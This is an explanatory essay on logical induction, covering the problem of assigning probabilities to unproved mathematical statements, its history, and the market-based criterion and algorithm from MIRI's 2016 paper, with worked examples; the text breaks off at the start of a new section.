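# Logical induction: a solved problem in reasoning about mathematics, and why AI safety has made little use of it

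## The problem of giving probabilities to unproved statements

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows. Thinking alone could remove it, but may take longer than anyone has. In 2016 five researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California that works on the safety of advanced AI, published a standard called logical induction for assigning probabilities under this kind of uncertainty, along with an algorithm that meets it. The problem is much older than MIRI and comes from a conflict between how people reason about mathematics and the rules of probability theory.

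No existing computer can calculate the 10^100th digit of pi, and most people would give each value from 0 to 9 a probability of about 10%. Yet the digit isn't random, as Yuan pointed out in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (2016), because its value is a mathematical fact. The 10% didn't rest on a theorem either, since at the time nobody had proved that the ten digits occur equally often in pi. Mathematicians similarly give a very large number N a probability of about 1/ln N of being prime before they try to divide it, or roughly 1 in 230 for a number near 10^100.

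People also hold opinions about famous conjectures. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) opened with the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of primes that then had plenty of evidence behind it but no proof. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof found with the company's model Claude. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reported that independent mathematicians confirmed the check a day later. The hypothesis had always followed from the axioms of mathematics, but nobody had derived it from them before.

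Uncertainty about unproved statements differs from ordinary uncertainty about the world. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a computer with one input wire and one output wire. An observer who knows the program may still be unsure of the output because an unseen coin toss determines the input. The observer can resolve this uncertainty only by looking at the coin. If the program instead computes whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even or odd, the observer has all the relevant information and is unsure only because they haven't done the calculation. Bayes' theorem gives a good account of how to learn from seeing the coin, but not of how to learn from doing the calculation.

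### Why probability theory rules out the 10%

An elementary law of probability rules out a 10% probability for the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. Under this law, if A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A, because B holds in every situation where A does. If the digit is a 7, that fact follows from the rules of arithmetic, so "1+1=2" implies it. A reasoner who obeys the law must then be as sure of the digit as of 1+1=2. If the digit is not a 7, the same argument applies to the claim's negation, so the claim must have probability 0.

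The technical name for obeying such laws across all logically related statements is coherence. In a definition that Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016) use in *Inductive Coherence*, a paper from the same group that came out some months before *Logical Induction*, a function P from sentences to numbers between 0 and 1 is coherent relative to a set of axioms if it meets two conditions:

- if the axioms prove φ, then P(φ) = 1;
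- if the axioms prove that φ and ψ cannot both be true, then P(φ or ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ).

The logician Haim Gaifman showed in 1964 that every coherent P amounts to a weighted mixture of all the complete and consistent ways of assigning "true" and "false" to the sentences of the language, so that P(φ) is the chance that φ is true in an assignment drawn at random from the mixture. A sentence that the axioms neither prove nor disprove can be true in part of the mixture and false in the rest, but a theorem is true in all of it. Coherent probabilities can thus express doubt about whether Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, is consistent (which those axioms cannot prove if they are consistent), but not about a digit of pi, which the axioms settle. A coherent reasoner is therefore logically omniscient, meaning that it knows every logical consequence of its beliefs.

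No computer program could be such a reasoner. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) proves this roughly as follows. Suppose a program could calculate coherent probabilities for every sentence of arithmetic. It could then go through the sentences one at a time, accepting either the sentence or its negation so that everything accepted so far keeps a joint probability above zero. The accepted sentences would make up a complete, consistent theory of arithmetic that a program can list, but no such theory exists, by Gödel's first incompleteness theorem.

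### The argument from betting

The usual defence of coherence is the Dutch book argument, which goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti in the 1930s. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to the reasoner, that together guarantee a loss. Coherent probabilities rule out every such set. The argument treats a probability as a price, so someone who gives φ a probability of 60% will buy or sell, for 60 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if φ is true. If the same person also prices "not φ" at 50 cents, a bookmaker can sell them both tickets for $1.10. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the buyer loses 10 cents whether or not φ is true.

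De Finetti's test also rules out some prices that add up correctly. Suppose the reasoner prices "the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7" at 10 cents and its negation at 90 cents. A bookmaker who has computed the digit buys the first ticket if the digit is a 7 and the second if it is not, and makes a certain profit. The digit is the same in every possible state of the world, so this counts as a Dutch book too. The philosopher Ellery Eells observed in 1990 that the bookmaker needs only one logical fact that the reasoner lacks. The two losses seem to deserve different verdicts, because the person who paid $1.10 could have found the mistake by adding two prices, while the person who lost on pi made no mistake that they had the means to find. De Finetti's test does not distinguish these cases, but *Logical Induction* later did so by limiting how much computation the bookmaker's strategy may use.

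### From Good to the problem of old evidence

The statistician I. J. Good had recognised the difficulty by 1950 and proposed a weaker form of coherence for reasoners with limited powers of deduction. In a 1967 paper, Leonard Savage asked for an extension of probability theory that would account for the effort of thinking. In another paper that year, Ian Hacking suggested that a rational person has to respect a logical relation only once they know of it, so P(A) may exceed P(B) until somebody proves that A implies B. Garrabrant and colleagues object that Hacking's rule gives no guidance on what the probabilities should be before the proof, when a mathematician suspects a connection but cannot yet show it.

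For some time one could regard all this as a harmless idealisation, on the ground that probability theory was meant for learning about the world and not for doing sums. Clark Glymour's book of 1980 made that harder to maintain. Glymour noted that scientists often support a new theory with facts known long before. Einstein argued for general relativity in 1915 from an anomaly in the orbit of Mercury that astronomers had established more than half a century earlier. But if the evidence e is already certain, then P(e) = 1 and P(e given T) = 1, and Bayes' theorem yields

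P(T given e) = P(e given T) × P(T) / P(e) = P(T).

The old evidence adds nothing to the theory T, which is plainly not how Einstein saw it.

In *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), Daniel Garber traced the puzzle to logical omniscience. In such a case, the discovery that T entails e raises the scientist's confidence. A logically omniscient scientist could never make that discovery, because they would have seen the entailment as soon as they thought of the theory. The idealisation therefore undermines the account of empirical learning as well. Garber also thought it absurd that coherence makes it irrational not to know the smallest prime above one million, when nobody thinks it irrational not to know how many volumes the Library of Congress holds.

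The philosopher David Corfield gave an example in a comment on Yuan's essay. Someone has derived a formula for the area of the curved surface of a cone with its tip cut off and is 50% sure of it. A friend points out that when the height is zero, the formula gives the correct area for a flat ring. A correct formula was bound to pass this test, but a wrong one might have passed by luck. If the chance that the formula was wrong and would pass anyway was 10%, the probability of a pass was 50% + 10% = 60%, and confidence in the formula rises to 0.5/0.6, about 83%. This is a sensible and ordinary use of Bayes' theorem, but it works only because the person gave a probability of 60% to a statement that simple algebra proves, which coherence forbids.

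Garber considered and rejected the idea that coherence is a goal a reasoner approaches but need not have reached at any given moment. A person who learns that T entails e could restore coherence by either raising or lowering their confidence in T, and the proposal gives no rule for choosing between them. Technical work over the next three decades ran into much the same weakness. Philosophers have not settled the matter. In *Logical omniscience*, Schwarz warns that "credence" is a theorist's term, and that the data against omniscience are ordinary observations, such as a bad chess move or a person's remark that they do not know the 12th digit of pi.

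### Attempts before 2016, and what they ruled out

In 2012 Abram Demski, then at the University of Southern California, proposed a way for a program to approach coherent probabilities even if it cannot have them. His process starts from some axioms and draws further sentences at random, favoring simple ones. It keeps each sentence that is consistent with those already kept and discards the rest. The probability of φ is the chance that the process keeps φ. No program can carry out the process exactly, because checking consistency may take forever, but a program can produce a series of estimates that converges on the right probability for each sentence.

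Coherence in the limit is a weak requirement. It is an asymptotic guarantee, which means it must hold as time goes to infinity but not by any particular date. A program could give 100% to both "this calculation outputs 0" and "this calculation outputs 1", correct these probabilities only when the calculation finishes, and still be coherent in the limit. Garrabrant and colleagues remark in *Inductive Coherence* that this defeats the purpose, which was to have reasonable probabilities before running the calculation.

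*Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (Marcus Hutter, Ng and two colleagues, 2012; final version 2013) starts with the properties that ideal probabilities should have and leaves computation for later. One requirement is that a reasoner should be able to learn general laws. A condition due to Gaifman requires the probability of "every x has property F" to equal the limit, as n grows, of the probability that the first n things all have it, so that someone who has checked every case has no doubt left. Another requirement is non-dogmatism, which means not giving probability zero to something that might be true, since no amount of evidence can raise a zero. The strongest form of non-dogmatism contradicts Gaifman's condition, but Hutter and colleagues proved that a milder form is compatible with it and that probabilities with all the properties on their list exist.

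Probability assignments that satisfy Gaifman's condition exist, but no program can even approximate them. Mercier and colleagues show why this is true for arithmetic. The axioms prove every true statement that a finite calculation can confirm. Gaifman's condition then fixes the probability of statements about all numbers, then of statements with one more "for every" or "there exists" in front, and so on. Every true sentence of arithmetic therefore has probability 1 and every false one has probability 0. By a theorem of Alfred Tarski, no formula of arithmetic can define which sentences are true, so no program can compute these probabilities.

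Keeping only a smaller part of the condition also causes problems, as Will Sawin of Princeton and Demski showed at a MIRI workshop in July 2013. The write-up came out in December 2014, according to MIRI's *New report* (2014). Their result concerns two classes of statement. A Π1 statement says that every number passes some test that a computer can perform, e.g. that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A Π2 statement has the form "for every x there is a y such that...", e.g. that for every number there is a larger pair of primes two apart. It seems reasonable to require that a reasoner who sees more and more examples of a true Π1 statement become certain of it. Sawin and Demski proved that any computable process that meets this requirement and some modest coherence conditions must give arbitrarily low limiting probabilities to some true Π2 statements.

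A false Π2 statement has a counterexample, some x for which no y works. "No y works for this x" is a true Π1 statement, so the process gives it a limiting probability of 1 and therefore gives the false Π2 statement a limiting probability of 0. Now suppose that every true Π2 statement had a limiting probability of at least 1%. A program could then sort true Π2 statements from false ones by running the process and checking whether the current estimate was above 0.5%. Its verdict on each statement might change at first but would eventually settle on the right answer. A result in computability theory rules out any such program, so some true Π2 statements must have limiting probabilities below 1%. The same argument works for any other positive threshold.

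Garrabrant and colleagues state that no computable method can be both coherent in the limit and eventually certain of every true Π1 statement. Relaxing coherence helps little, because a computable, non-dogmatic method that learns all the true Π1 statements cannot satisfy even a very weak version of it. In 2016 they therefore dropped the requirement that a method eventually become certain of every true Π1 statement.

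### MIRI's agenda

By then logical uncertainty had become part of a research programme on AI. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) set out MIRI's research agenda in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. In its largest part, "highly reliable agent designs", they called for a mathematical account of how an agent should reason and decide if people are to rely on it in situations its programmers never foresaw. This part covered four topics: how an agent should model a world that contains the agent itself, how it should make decisions, how it should reason under logical uncertainty, and how it could trust the reasoning of a successor more intelligent than itself.

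Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the third topic with a box that contains a complicated chain of ramps and levers. A ball goes in at the top and leaves by one of two chutes. Standard probability theory allows doubt about which machine is in the box, but assumes that anyone who knows the machine knows where the ball will come out. A real reasoner can know exactly how the machine is built and still be unsure which chute the ball will take. Soares and Fallenstein thought that almost all of an advanced AI's reasoning would involve this kind of uncertainty, e.g. when it predicts the effects of a plan or a piece of software, and that the work on world-models and on decisions would also need a theory of it. They judged none of the existing proposals fully satisfactory, including Demski's, and added that it was "not yet clear which properties are desirable" or which were possible.

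In *Inductive Coherence* (April 2016), Garrabrant and colleagues gave a partial answer. They required a program's probabilities to respect any logical pattern that some procedure can generate in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. Computer scientists use this as a rough stand-in for "feasible in practice". Suppose that a fast procedure writes out an endless series of theorems whose shortest proofs grow explosively in length. An inductively coherent program must give successive theorems probabilities that approach 1, without waiting for the proofs. Garrabrant and colleagues described a program that does this. But their conditions refer only to what the axioms prove, not to how often similar statements turn out to be true, so they do not supply the 10% for a digit of pi. Two other papers that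 year tried to state the statistical requirement separately, before *Logical Induction* derived both kinds of pattern from a single condition about betting.

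## The logical induction criterion and the algorithm that meets it

That condition keeps the Dutch book argument's link between probabilities and prices but limits the bookmaker. In Yuan's summary, a bookmaker with limited computing power must not be able to win arbitrarily large sums from the reasoner without risking arbitrarily large losses. To make this exact, Garrabrant and colleagues had to define the reasoner's prices, the value of a bet on an unproved statement, which betting strategies are allowed, and what it means for a strategy to beat the reasoner.

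### Prices, theorems and worlds

A pricing is a computable function P that gives every sentence φ of a formal language a rational number between 0 and 1. The number is the price of a share in φ, which is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if φ is false. A market is a computable sequence of pricings, one for each day:

P₁, P₂, P₃, …

As in the Dutch book argument, the reasoner has to buy and sell at the same price, so Pₙ(φ) = 0.75 means that its probability for φ on day n is 75%. The sentences can be about anything the language can express, including what a program will do. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, gives the example of a program that is about to play a game against another program and has not yet proved whether its opponent will cooperate. Until it finds a proof, it needs a probability for "the opponent cooperates", which the sentence's price would provide.

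Garrabrant and colleagues picture the market as a spreadsheet with a row for each sentence and a column for each day. On the nth day, the reasoner fills in the nth column with prices. Writing the prices down separates what the reasoner already believes from what it could work out. Most people know at once that 1+1+1+1 is even, but with a much longer sum of ones they have to count.

A deductive process is a computable sequence of finite sets of sentences, each of which contains the one before:

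D₁ ⊆ D₂ ⊆ D₃ ⊆ …

Dₙ holds the theorems known by day n. In the standard example, it contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters. Another example is an official database to which mathematicians submit machine-checked proofs. The reasoner's task is to assign sensible probabilities to sentences before they appear in Dₙ.

A share in a sentence has no definite value until the sentence or its negation appears in the deductive process, so the framework values the share separately in each "world" that the theorems so far leave open. A world W assigns 1 (true) or 0 (false) to every sentence. It is propositionally consistent if it follows the rules for "not", "and", "or" and "if". For example, φ and ¬φ ("not φ") must get opposite values, and "φ and ψ" must be true exactly when both parts are. This test treats 1+1=2, or any sentence that begins with "for every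 x", as a single unit, so some propositionally consistent worlds make 1+1=2 false. These worlds are ruled out on the day that 1+1=2 appears in the deductive process. The set PC(Dₙ) contains the propositionally consistent worlds in which every sentence in Dₙ is true. Garrabrant and colleagues informally call these the plausible worlds of day n.

The test has to be this shallow because no program can decide in general whether a set of sentences is consistent with arithmetic. But a program can check whether a finite list of sentences is propositionally consistent by trying every combination of true and false.

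### Traders and their orders

A trading strategy for day n fixes how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell, given the prices up to and including that day. In symbols it is a sum

Tₙ = ξ₁ × (φ₁ − Pₙ(φ₁)) + … + ξₖ × (φₖ − Pₙ(φₖ)).

Each bracket means "receive one share and pay today's price for it", and ξ is the number of shares, with a minus sign for a sale. For example, buying 3 shares of φ at 40 cents and selling 2 shares of ψ at 30 cents costs $1.20 − $0.60 = $0.60. Every order has a net value of zero at that day's prices, so a strategy can gain only where the truth differs from the price.

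The quantities ξ are formulas built from rational constants and the prices of any sentences on any day so far. The allowed operations are addition, multiplication, taking the larger of two numbers, and 1/max(1, x), which allows division but never by zero. For example, max(0, P₆(φ) − P₇(ψ)) gives 0.3 if φ cost 50 cents on day 6 and ψ cost 20 cents on day 7, and it gives 0 if φ was cheaper than ψ on those days. All these formulas are continuous, meaning that a small enough change in the prices changes the order by as little as one likes.

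Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate the definition with a strategy that trades a statement against its double negation. Let d be the price of ¬¬φ on day 5 minus the price of φ. The strategy is

T₅ = d × (φ − P₅(φ)) − d × (¬¬φ − P₅(¬¬φ)).

Suppose φ costs 50 cents and ¬¬φ costs 70 cents, so d = 0.2. The strategy buys 0.2 of a share in φ for 10 cents and sells 0.2 of a share in ¬¬φ for 14 cents. The two sentences have the same truth value in every propositionally consistent world, so their payoffs cancel, leaving a profit of 4 cents. If ¬¬φ is cheaper, d is negative, and the strategy uses the same formula to buy ¬¬φ and sell φ. The profit doesn't depend on whether φ is true or what φ is about.

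A trader is a sequence of strategies T₁, T₂, T₃, …, one for each day. It is efficiently computable if some program can write out the strategy for day n in a number of steps that is polynomial in n, such as n³, so the program has more time each day. The program doesn't have to calculate the market's prices, because the formula it writes only refers to them. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter account without the proofs, notes that polynomial time is not crucial to the definition. A stricter limit, such as a fixed multiple of n² steps, would exclude some traders, and the resulting market would miss more patterns but take less time to run.

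### Exploitation and the criterion

After n days a trader holds some cash, which may be a debt, and some shares. Its net worth in a world W is W(T₁ + … + Tₙ), where a share counts as $1 if its sentence is true in W and as nothing otherwise. The trader exploits the market if the set of all its plausible net worths,

{ W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) : n is any day and W is any world in PC(Dₙ) },

has a lower bound but no upper bound.

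Suppose a market always prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents, a trader buys one share a day, and the theorem appears in the deductive process on day 100. On day 99 there is still a plausible world in which 1+1=2 is false, and in that world the trader is down $49.50. From day 100 on, each share is worth $1 in every plausible world, so the trader is up $50 on day 100 and $500 on day 1,000. The trader exploits the market because its losses never exceed $49.50 while its gains have no limit.

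A trader that keeps making money still does not exploit the market if its possible losses grow without limit. Suppose it buys 10 shares of φ at a low price and sells them after the price rises, then does the same with 100 shares, then with 1,000, and so on. It profits on every round, but while it holds each batch, φ is false in some plausible world, and there it would lose everything it paid for the shares.

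A trader can exploit the market even if its shares never pay out. Suppose the axioms prove "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ separately. A trader who buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents has spent $5. Once "φ or ψ" appears in the deductive process, at least one of the two is true in every plausible world, so the holding is worth at least $10. If those prices persist, the trader can exploit the market by repeating the purchase indefinitely.

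The criterion itself is now short. A market satisfies the logical induction criterion, relative to a given deductive process, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it, and a market that satisfies the criterion is a logical inductor. In slides for a talk in August 2016, Garrabrant and colleagues wrote the condition as an implication that has to hold for every polynomial-time trader T:

if the minimum plausible worth of T > −∞, then the maximum plausible worth of T < +∞.

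Informally they called it "a financial solution to the computer science problem of metamathematics".

The person who paid $1.10 for two tickets worth $1 together failed de Finetti's test, and so did the person who sold a ticket on a digit of pi to someone who had computed the digit. The new criterion allows both mistakes, provided they happen only a limited number of times. A trader's program may have any particular digit of pi built into it, but it can gain only a limited amount from that digit before the reasoner corrects the price. To exploit the market, the trader needs a polynomial-time method that keeps finding mistakes forever. The criterion is stricter than de Finetti's test in another respect, because a Dutch book has to win in every possible world, whereas a trader with bounded losses exploits the market even if its unlimited gains are only possible rather than guaranteed.

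The criterion also has to hold against every efficient trader, so a market that one trader can't exploit may still fail it. Suppose that φ and ¬¬φ differ in price by 1/n dollars on day n. A trader that uses the double-negation strategy every day earns 1/n² dollars on day n. Its total earnings approach about $1.64, so it doesn't exploit the market. Another trader can use the same strategy with orders n times as large and earn 1/n dollars on day n, still without risk. Its total earnings, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … dollars, grow without bound, so the gap has to close faster than 1/n.

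### Why orders must vary continuously with prices

The orders on day n depend on that day's prices, but a market that can withstand those orders has to set the prices based on the orders. This circular dependence could easily have no solution. Because the market is a program, arithmetic can express statements about its prices, and a standard technique for building self-referential sentences yields a sentence χ that is true if and only if its price on day n is below 50 cents.

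If χ costs less than 50 cents, it is true, and anyone who buys a share gains more than 50 cents. If χ costs 50 cents or more, it is false, and anyone who sells a share gains at least 50 cents. A trader that buys one share whenever the price is below 50 cents and sells one otherwise therefore gains at least 50 cents whatever price the reasoner sets. No price clears the market, because this trader buys or sells at every price. With an endless supply of similar sentences, it could repeat the gain indefinitely, so no market could satisfy the criterion if such traders counted.

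A continuous trader can only approximate this strategy. Suppose it buys one share at any price up to 40 cents, sells one share at any price of 60 cents or more, and in between orders 10 × (0.5 − p) shares at price p. Its order is zero at exactly 50 cents, so the market clears there. At that price χ is false and a sale would be profitable, but the trader sells nothing. If it moved its turning point down to 49 cents, the market would clear there instead. χ would then be true and a purchase would be profitable, but the trader would buy nothing. A steeper slope doesn't help, because an order that changes from buying to selling without a jump must be zero at some price in between. Garrabrant and colleagues interpret continuity as a limit on how precisely traders can read the prices.

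The same reasoning determines the prices a logical inductor assigns to such sentences. If the sentence for each day n is "my price on day n is below p", the price it assigns to that sentence on day n converges to p as n grows. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to a friend with a precise brain scanner who asks how likely you think it is that at 10am tomorrow you will give this very claim a probability below 80%. Confidence in the claim would make it false and doubt would make it true, so the only stable response is a probability so close to 80% that you can't tell whether the scanner will find it above or below.

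### Finding prices that no trader can exploit

The main theorem is that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process. The proof constructs one with an algorithm called LIA. Each day, LIA combines a growing number of traders into one "trading firm" and then sets prices at which the firm can gain almost nothing.

LIA first needs a list of the efficient traders. No program can decide in general which other programs run in polynomial time, so LIA lists every pair of a program and a polynomial. On day n, it runs the kth program on the input n for at most the number of steps that the paired polynomial allows. If the program has produced a valid trading strategy by then, LIA uses it. If not, the kth trader places no order that day. The resulting list contains all the efficient traders and no others. The kth trader joins the firm on day k.

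The firm could not safely include these traders as they are, because some of them lose without limit. LIA therefore caps each trader's losses at a whole number of dollars, b. If the trader's net worth has already fallen to −b or lower in some world that was plausible at the time, it can place no more orders. Otherwise LIA multiplies the day's order by the smallest value, over all plausible worlds W, of

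1 / max(1, L(W)/M(W)),

where L(W) is what the order would lose in W and M(W) is b plus the trader's net worth in W before the order. If a trader with a cap of $5 has already lost $3 in some plausible world and now places an order that could lose another $4 there, LIA halves the order. A trader whose losses would never have reached the cap keeps its orders unchanged. The rule uses only operations that trading formulas already allow, so the reduced orders are still continuous.

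Theorems affect the algorithm only through these budgets and through whatever the traders' own programs work out. While φ is undecided, a trader that has bought φ has money tied up, because φ is false in some plausible worlds. When the deductive process proves φ, those worlds are no longer plausible, and the trader can bet the money again, along with its profit. A trader that sold φ never gets its money back. LIA has no built-in knowledge of what the sentences mean. Garrabrant and colleagues note that the deductive process in effect sends it a series of messages such as "sentence 92305 or sentence 19666 is true".

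The right cap for a given trader is impossible to know in advance, so the firm includes a copy of every trader with every cap. The copy of trader k with cap b has a weight of 1/2ᵏ⁺ᵇ, and the firm's order is the weighted sum

Σ 1/2ᵏ⁺ᵇ × (order of trader k with cap b), over all k and b.

LIA can finish this calculation despite the infinite number of copies, because on day n only the first n traders have joined, and above some level the cap doesn't affect anything a trader has ordered so far. The copies with caps above that level are therefore identical, and LIA can add up their weights in one step.

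With these weights the firm can lose at most $2, since the sum of b/2ᵏ⁺ᵇ over all k and b is 2. It also exploits the market if any efficient trader does. Suppose trader 10 exploits the market and never loses as much as $5. Its copy with a cap of $5 places the same orders once it joins, and the firm owns 1/32,768 of that copy. When the copy's plausible worth reaches $1 million, the firm's share is worth about $30, and everything else in the firm has lost at most $2. As the copy's worth grows without limit, so does the firm's. Oscar Cunningham, in a comment on Yuan's essay, called the firm a "super-bookie" and pointed out that it is computable but not efficiently computable. It has to run programs with ever larger time limits, and no single polynomial bounds them all.

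The remaining task is to set prices against this one trader. Let V be a list of prices for the sentences that the firm trades on day n, and let T(V) be the firm's order at those prices. Garrabrant and colleagues define an adjustment that raises the price of whatever the firm buys and lowers the price of whatever it sells:

new price of φ = V(φ) + (shares of φ in T(V)), cut off at 0 and 1.

"Logical Induction" acknowledges that adding a number of shares to a price is odd, but the method works. With k sentences, the possible price lists form a k-dimensional cube, and the adjustment is a continuous map from this cube to itself. Brouwer's fixed point theorem states that every such map leaves at least one point unchanged. With one sentence, this means only that a continuous curve from the left edge of a square to the right edge must meet the diagonal. Without continuity, there may be no such point,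 as with the discontinuous trader from the previous example, whose adjustment sends every price below 50 cents to $1 and every other price to 0.

At a fixed point the firm can buy a sentence only if its price is already $1, because otherwise the adjustment would raise the price. Similarly, it can sell a sentence only if its price is already 0. Nobody can profit by paying $1 for a share that is worth at most $1, or by giving away a share for nothing. The firm's gain on φ in a world W is

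(shares of φ) × (W(φ) − V(φ)),

and this is never positive. The same is true of the sum over all sentences, in every world, plausible or not.

Brouwer's theorem doesn't provide a way to calculate the fixed point, and the prices there may be irrational, so LIA uses an approximation. On day n it tries finite lists of rational prices one at a time until it finds one at which the firm gains at most 1/2ⁿ dollars in any world. It can check each list in finite time because only the truth values of the sentences in the order matter. The search always ends because the firm's order is continuous, so every list close enough to the fixed point passes, and there are rational lists arbitrarily close to it. For example, a firm that orders 0.5 − p² shares of one sentence stops trading at p = √0.5, or 0.7071…. At a price of 0.7 it orders 0.01 of a share and can gain at most $0.003. That passes on day 7, when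 the limit is 1/128 of a dollar, but not on day 10, when it is 1/1,024. A price of 0.707 passes on both days. Sentences that the firm doesn't trade get a price of 0 for now.

Each day, LIA builds the firm's strategy from the past prices, finds new prices in response to that strategy, and adds them to the record. The market has an advantage over the traders because it has the firm's complete formula before it sets any price.

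The firm gains at most $1/2 on day 1, $1/4 on day 2, $1/8 on day 3 and so on, so its net worth stays below $1 in every world and it does not exploit the market. Since the firm would exploit the market if any efficient trader did, no efficient trader does, and LIA is a logical inductor. The same argument limits how much each trader can win. The copy of trader 10 with a cap of $5 can never gain more than 3 × 32,768 = $98,304, because otherwise the firm would gain more than $1 even after losing $2 elsewhere. Traders further down the list have higher limits, but the criterion only requires that each limit be finite, and they all are.

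### A market with two traders

A toy version of the firm has two traders with equal weight and one statement, φ. The first trader values φ at 0.9 and the second at 0.4, and each orders half the gap between its value and the price p. Their orders are (0.9 − p)/2 and (0.4 − p)/2, which add up to 0.65 − p, so the market clears at a price of 0.65. At this price the first trader buys 0.125 of a share and the second sells 0.125. The adjustment adds the total order to the price, so it reaches 0.65 in one step from any starting price: p + (0.65 − p) = 0.65.

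If the deductive process proves φ, the first trader gains 0.125 × 0.35 = $0.04375 and the second loses the same amount. If it refutes φ, the first loses 0.125 × 0.65 = $0.08125 and the second gains that much. The market breaks even in both cases. The slides by Garrabrant and colleagues present this as the basic idea for dealing with finitely many traders, who mostly trade with each other and take little of the market's money when prices are well chosen.

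To see how the market learns, suppose the two traders face a new statement every day, the deductive process proves each one by the next day, and each trader has a loss cap of $1. The second trader loses $0.04375 a day, or $0.9625 over 22 days. On day 23 the cap reduces its order, and from day 24 it places no orders. The price then rises to 0.9, where the first trader orders nothing. If all the statements had stayed undecided, the first trader would have reached its cap first, on day 13, because it risks more each day ($0.08125), and the price would have fallen to 0.4.

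LIA's firm reacts more gradually, because it holds copies of each trader with caps of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and each copy has half the weight of the one before. Each further dollar a trader loses therefore halves its influence. In the example, the price would climb from 0.65 to about 0.73, then to 0.80, and so on towards 0.9. In LIA it would keep rising past 0.9, because new traders keep joining, and some of them buy every statement in the series as long as it costs noticeably less than $1.

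The toy example also has only one price to find each day, and each order is a linear function of that price, so simple algebra gives the answer. In LIA, the order for one sentence can depend on the prices of many others, as in the double-negation strategy, so LIA has to search for the prices. With k sentences, this search may have to test each candidate list of prices against 2ᵏ combinations of true and false. The toy traders also use fixed values of 0.9 and 0.4, whereas the traders on LIA's list include every polynomial-time method of looking for patterns in the statements and in past prices.

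## The case that it solved the problem

The logical induction criterion concerns only what traders can win. People who think that logical induction solved the problem point out that the criterion still implies sensible probabilities for digits of pi, calibration and a reasoner's knowledge of its own beliefs, though it mentions none of them.

Garrabrant and colleagues list 17 desiderata, properties one might want in a reasoner that isn't logically omniscient. Most come from earlier writers. In 1962, for example, the logician Jaakko Hintikka proposed that anyone who knows something should also know that they know it, and in 1964 Gaifman formalised coherence in the limit.

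| | Desideratum | What it asks for | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computability | A program can calculate the probabilities and refine them | Yes, by design |
| 2 | Coherence in the limit | The final probabilities obey the laws of probability | Yes |
| 3 | Approximate coherence | Probabilities respect logical relations between statements that nobody has yet proved | Yes |
| 4 | Statistical patterns | Without better information, a statement's probability is the rate at which similar statements are true | Yes |
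| 5 | Calibration | About 30% of the statements with a probability of 30% are true | Yes |
| 6 | Non-dogmatism | No certainty without proof | Yes |
| 7 | Uniform non-dogmatism | Some probability for every consistent theory whose axioms a program can list | Yes |
| 8 | Universal inductivity | With enough time, predictions as good as those of an ideal learner | Yes |
| 9 | Approximate Bayesianism | Conditional probabilities that behave sensibly | Yes |
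| 10 | Introspection | Knowledge of one's own beliefs | Yes |
| 11 | Self-trust | An expectation that one's later beliefs will be more accurate | Yes |
| 12 | Approximate inexploitability | No practical way to run a Dutch book | Yes, by design |
| 13 | Gaifman inductivity | Certainty about a general law as the checked cases approach all cases | No |
| 14 | Efficiency | Fast enough to use | No |
| 15 | Decision rationality | Effort goes to the questions that matter for a decision | No |
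| 16 | Counterpossible questions | Sensible answers about what would follow from a mathematical falsehood | Unclear |
| 17 | Old evidence | Facts known long before can support a new theory | Unclear |

Garrabrant and colleagues designed their algorithm for only two of these, computability and inexploitability, and proved that ten more follow. Deriving ten properties from one condition is more impressive than writing down ten axioms to get them, which anyone can do. The argument for Bayesian probability theory has the same form.

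The proofs all work in roughly the same way. If the prices lacked some property, a polynomial-time trader could use the failure to make money forever at limited risk, which the criterion rules out.

### Prices settle down and become coherent

The convergence theorem states that the price of every statement φ approaches a limit, P∞(φ). Suppose instead that the price of φ falls below 40 cents and rises above 60 cents infinitely often. A trader could buy at the low price and sell at the high one, but the simplest way of doing this breaks two rules. Its orders jump at 40 and 60 cents, and if it buys a share on every cheap day, its possible losses may be unbounded.

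The trader in the proof therefore phases its orders in and never holds more than one share. If it holds H shares at the start of a day, its order is

(1 − H) × low − H × high.

Here "low" rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the price falls from 45 to 40 cents, and "high" rises from 0 to 1 as the price goes from 55 to 60 cents. The trader thus buys at least 5 cents below the midpoint of 50 cents and sells at least 5 cents above it, which gives

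cash ≥ −$0.50 + $0.05 × (total number of shares bought and sold).

The price keeps swinging, so the trader's holding keeps moving between zero and one share, and the total in the brackets grows without limit. The trader never owes more than 50 cents and gets rich whether or not φ is true. It therefore exploits the market, so in a logical inductor the price must converge.

The other traders in this section need the same two repairs, but their strategies are easier to follow without them.

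The limiting prices are also coherent. A theorem's price must approach $1, or a trader could profit as in the example of 1+1=2. Suppose φ and ψ cannot both be true, and φ costs 30 cents, ψ 40 cents and "φ or ψ" 60 cents. Once the deductive process has ruled out the case where both are true, a trader can sell one share each of φ and ψ for a total of 70 cents and buy a share of "φ or ψ" for 60. The payoffs cancel in every plausible world, so the trader keeps 10 cents and can repeat the trade the next day. Demski's 2012 process was already coherent in the limit, so the case for logical induction rests more on how prices behave before the limit.

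### Patterns that outrun proof

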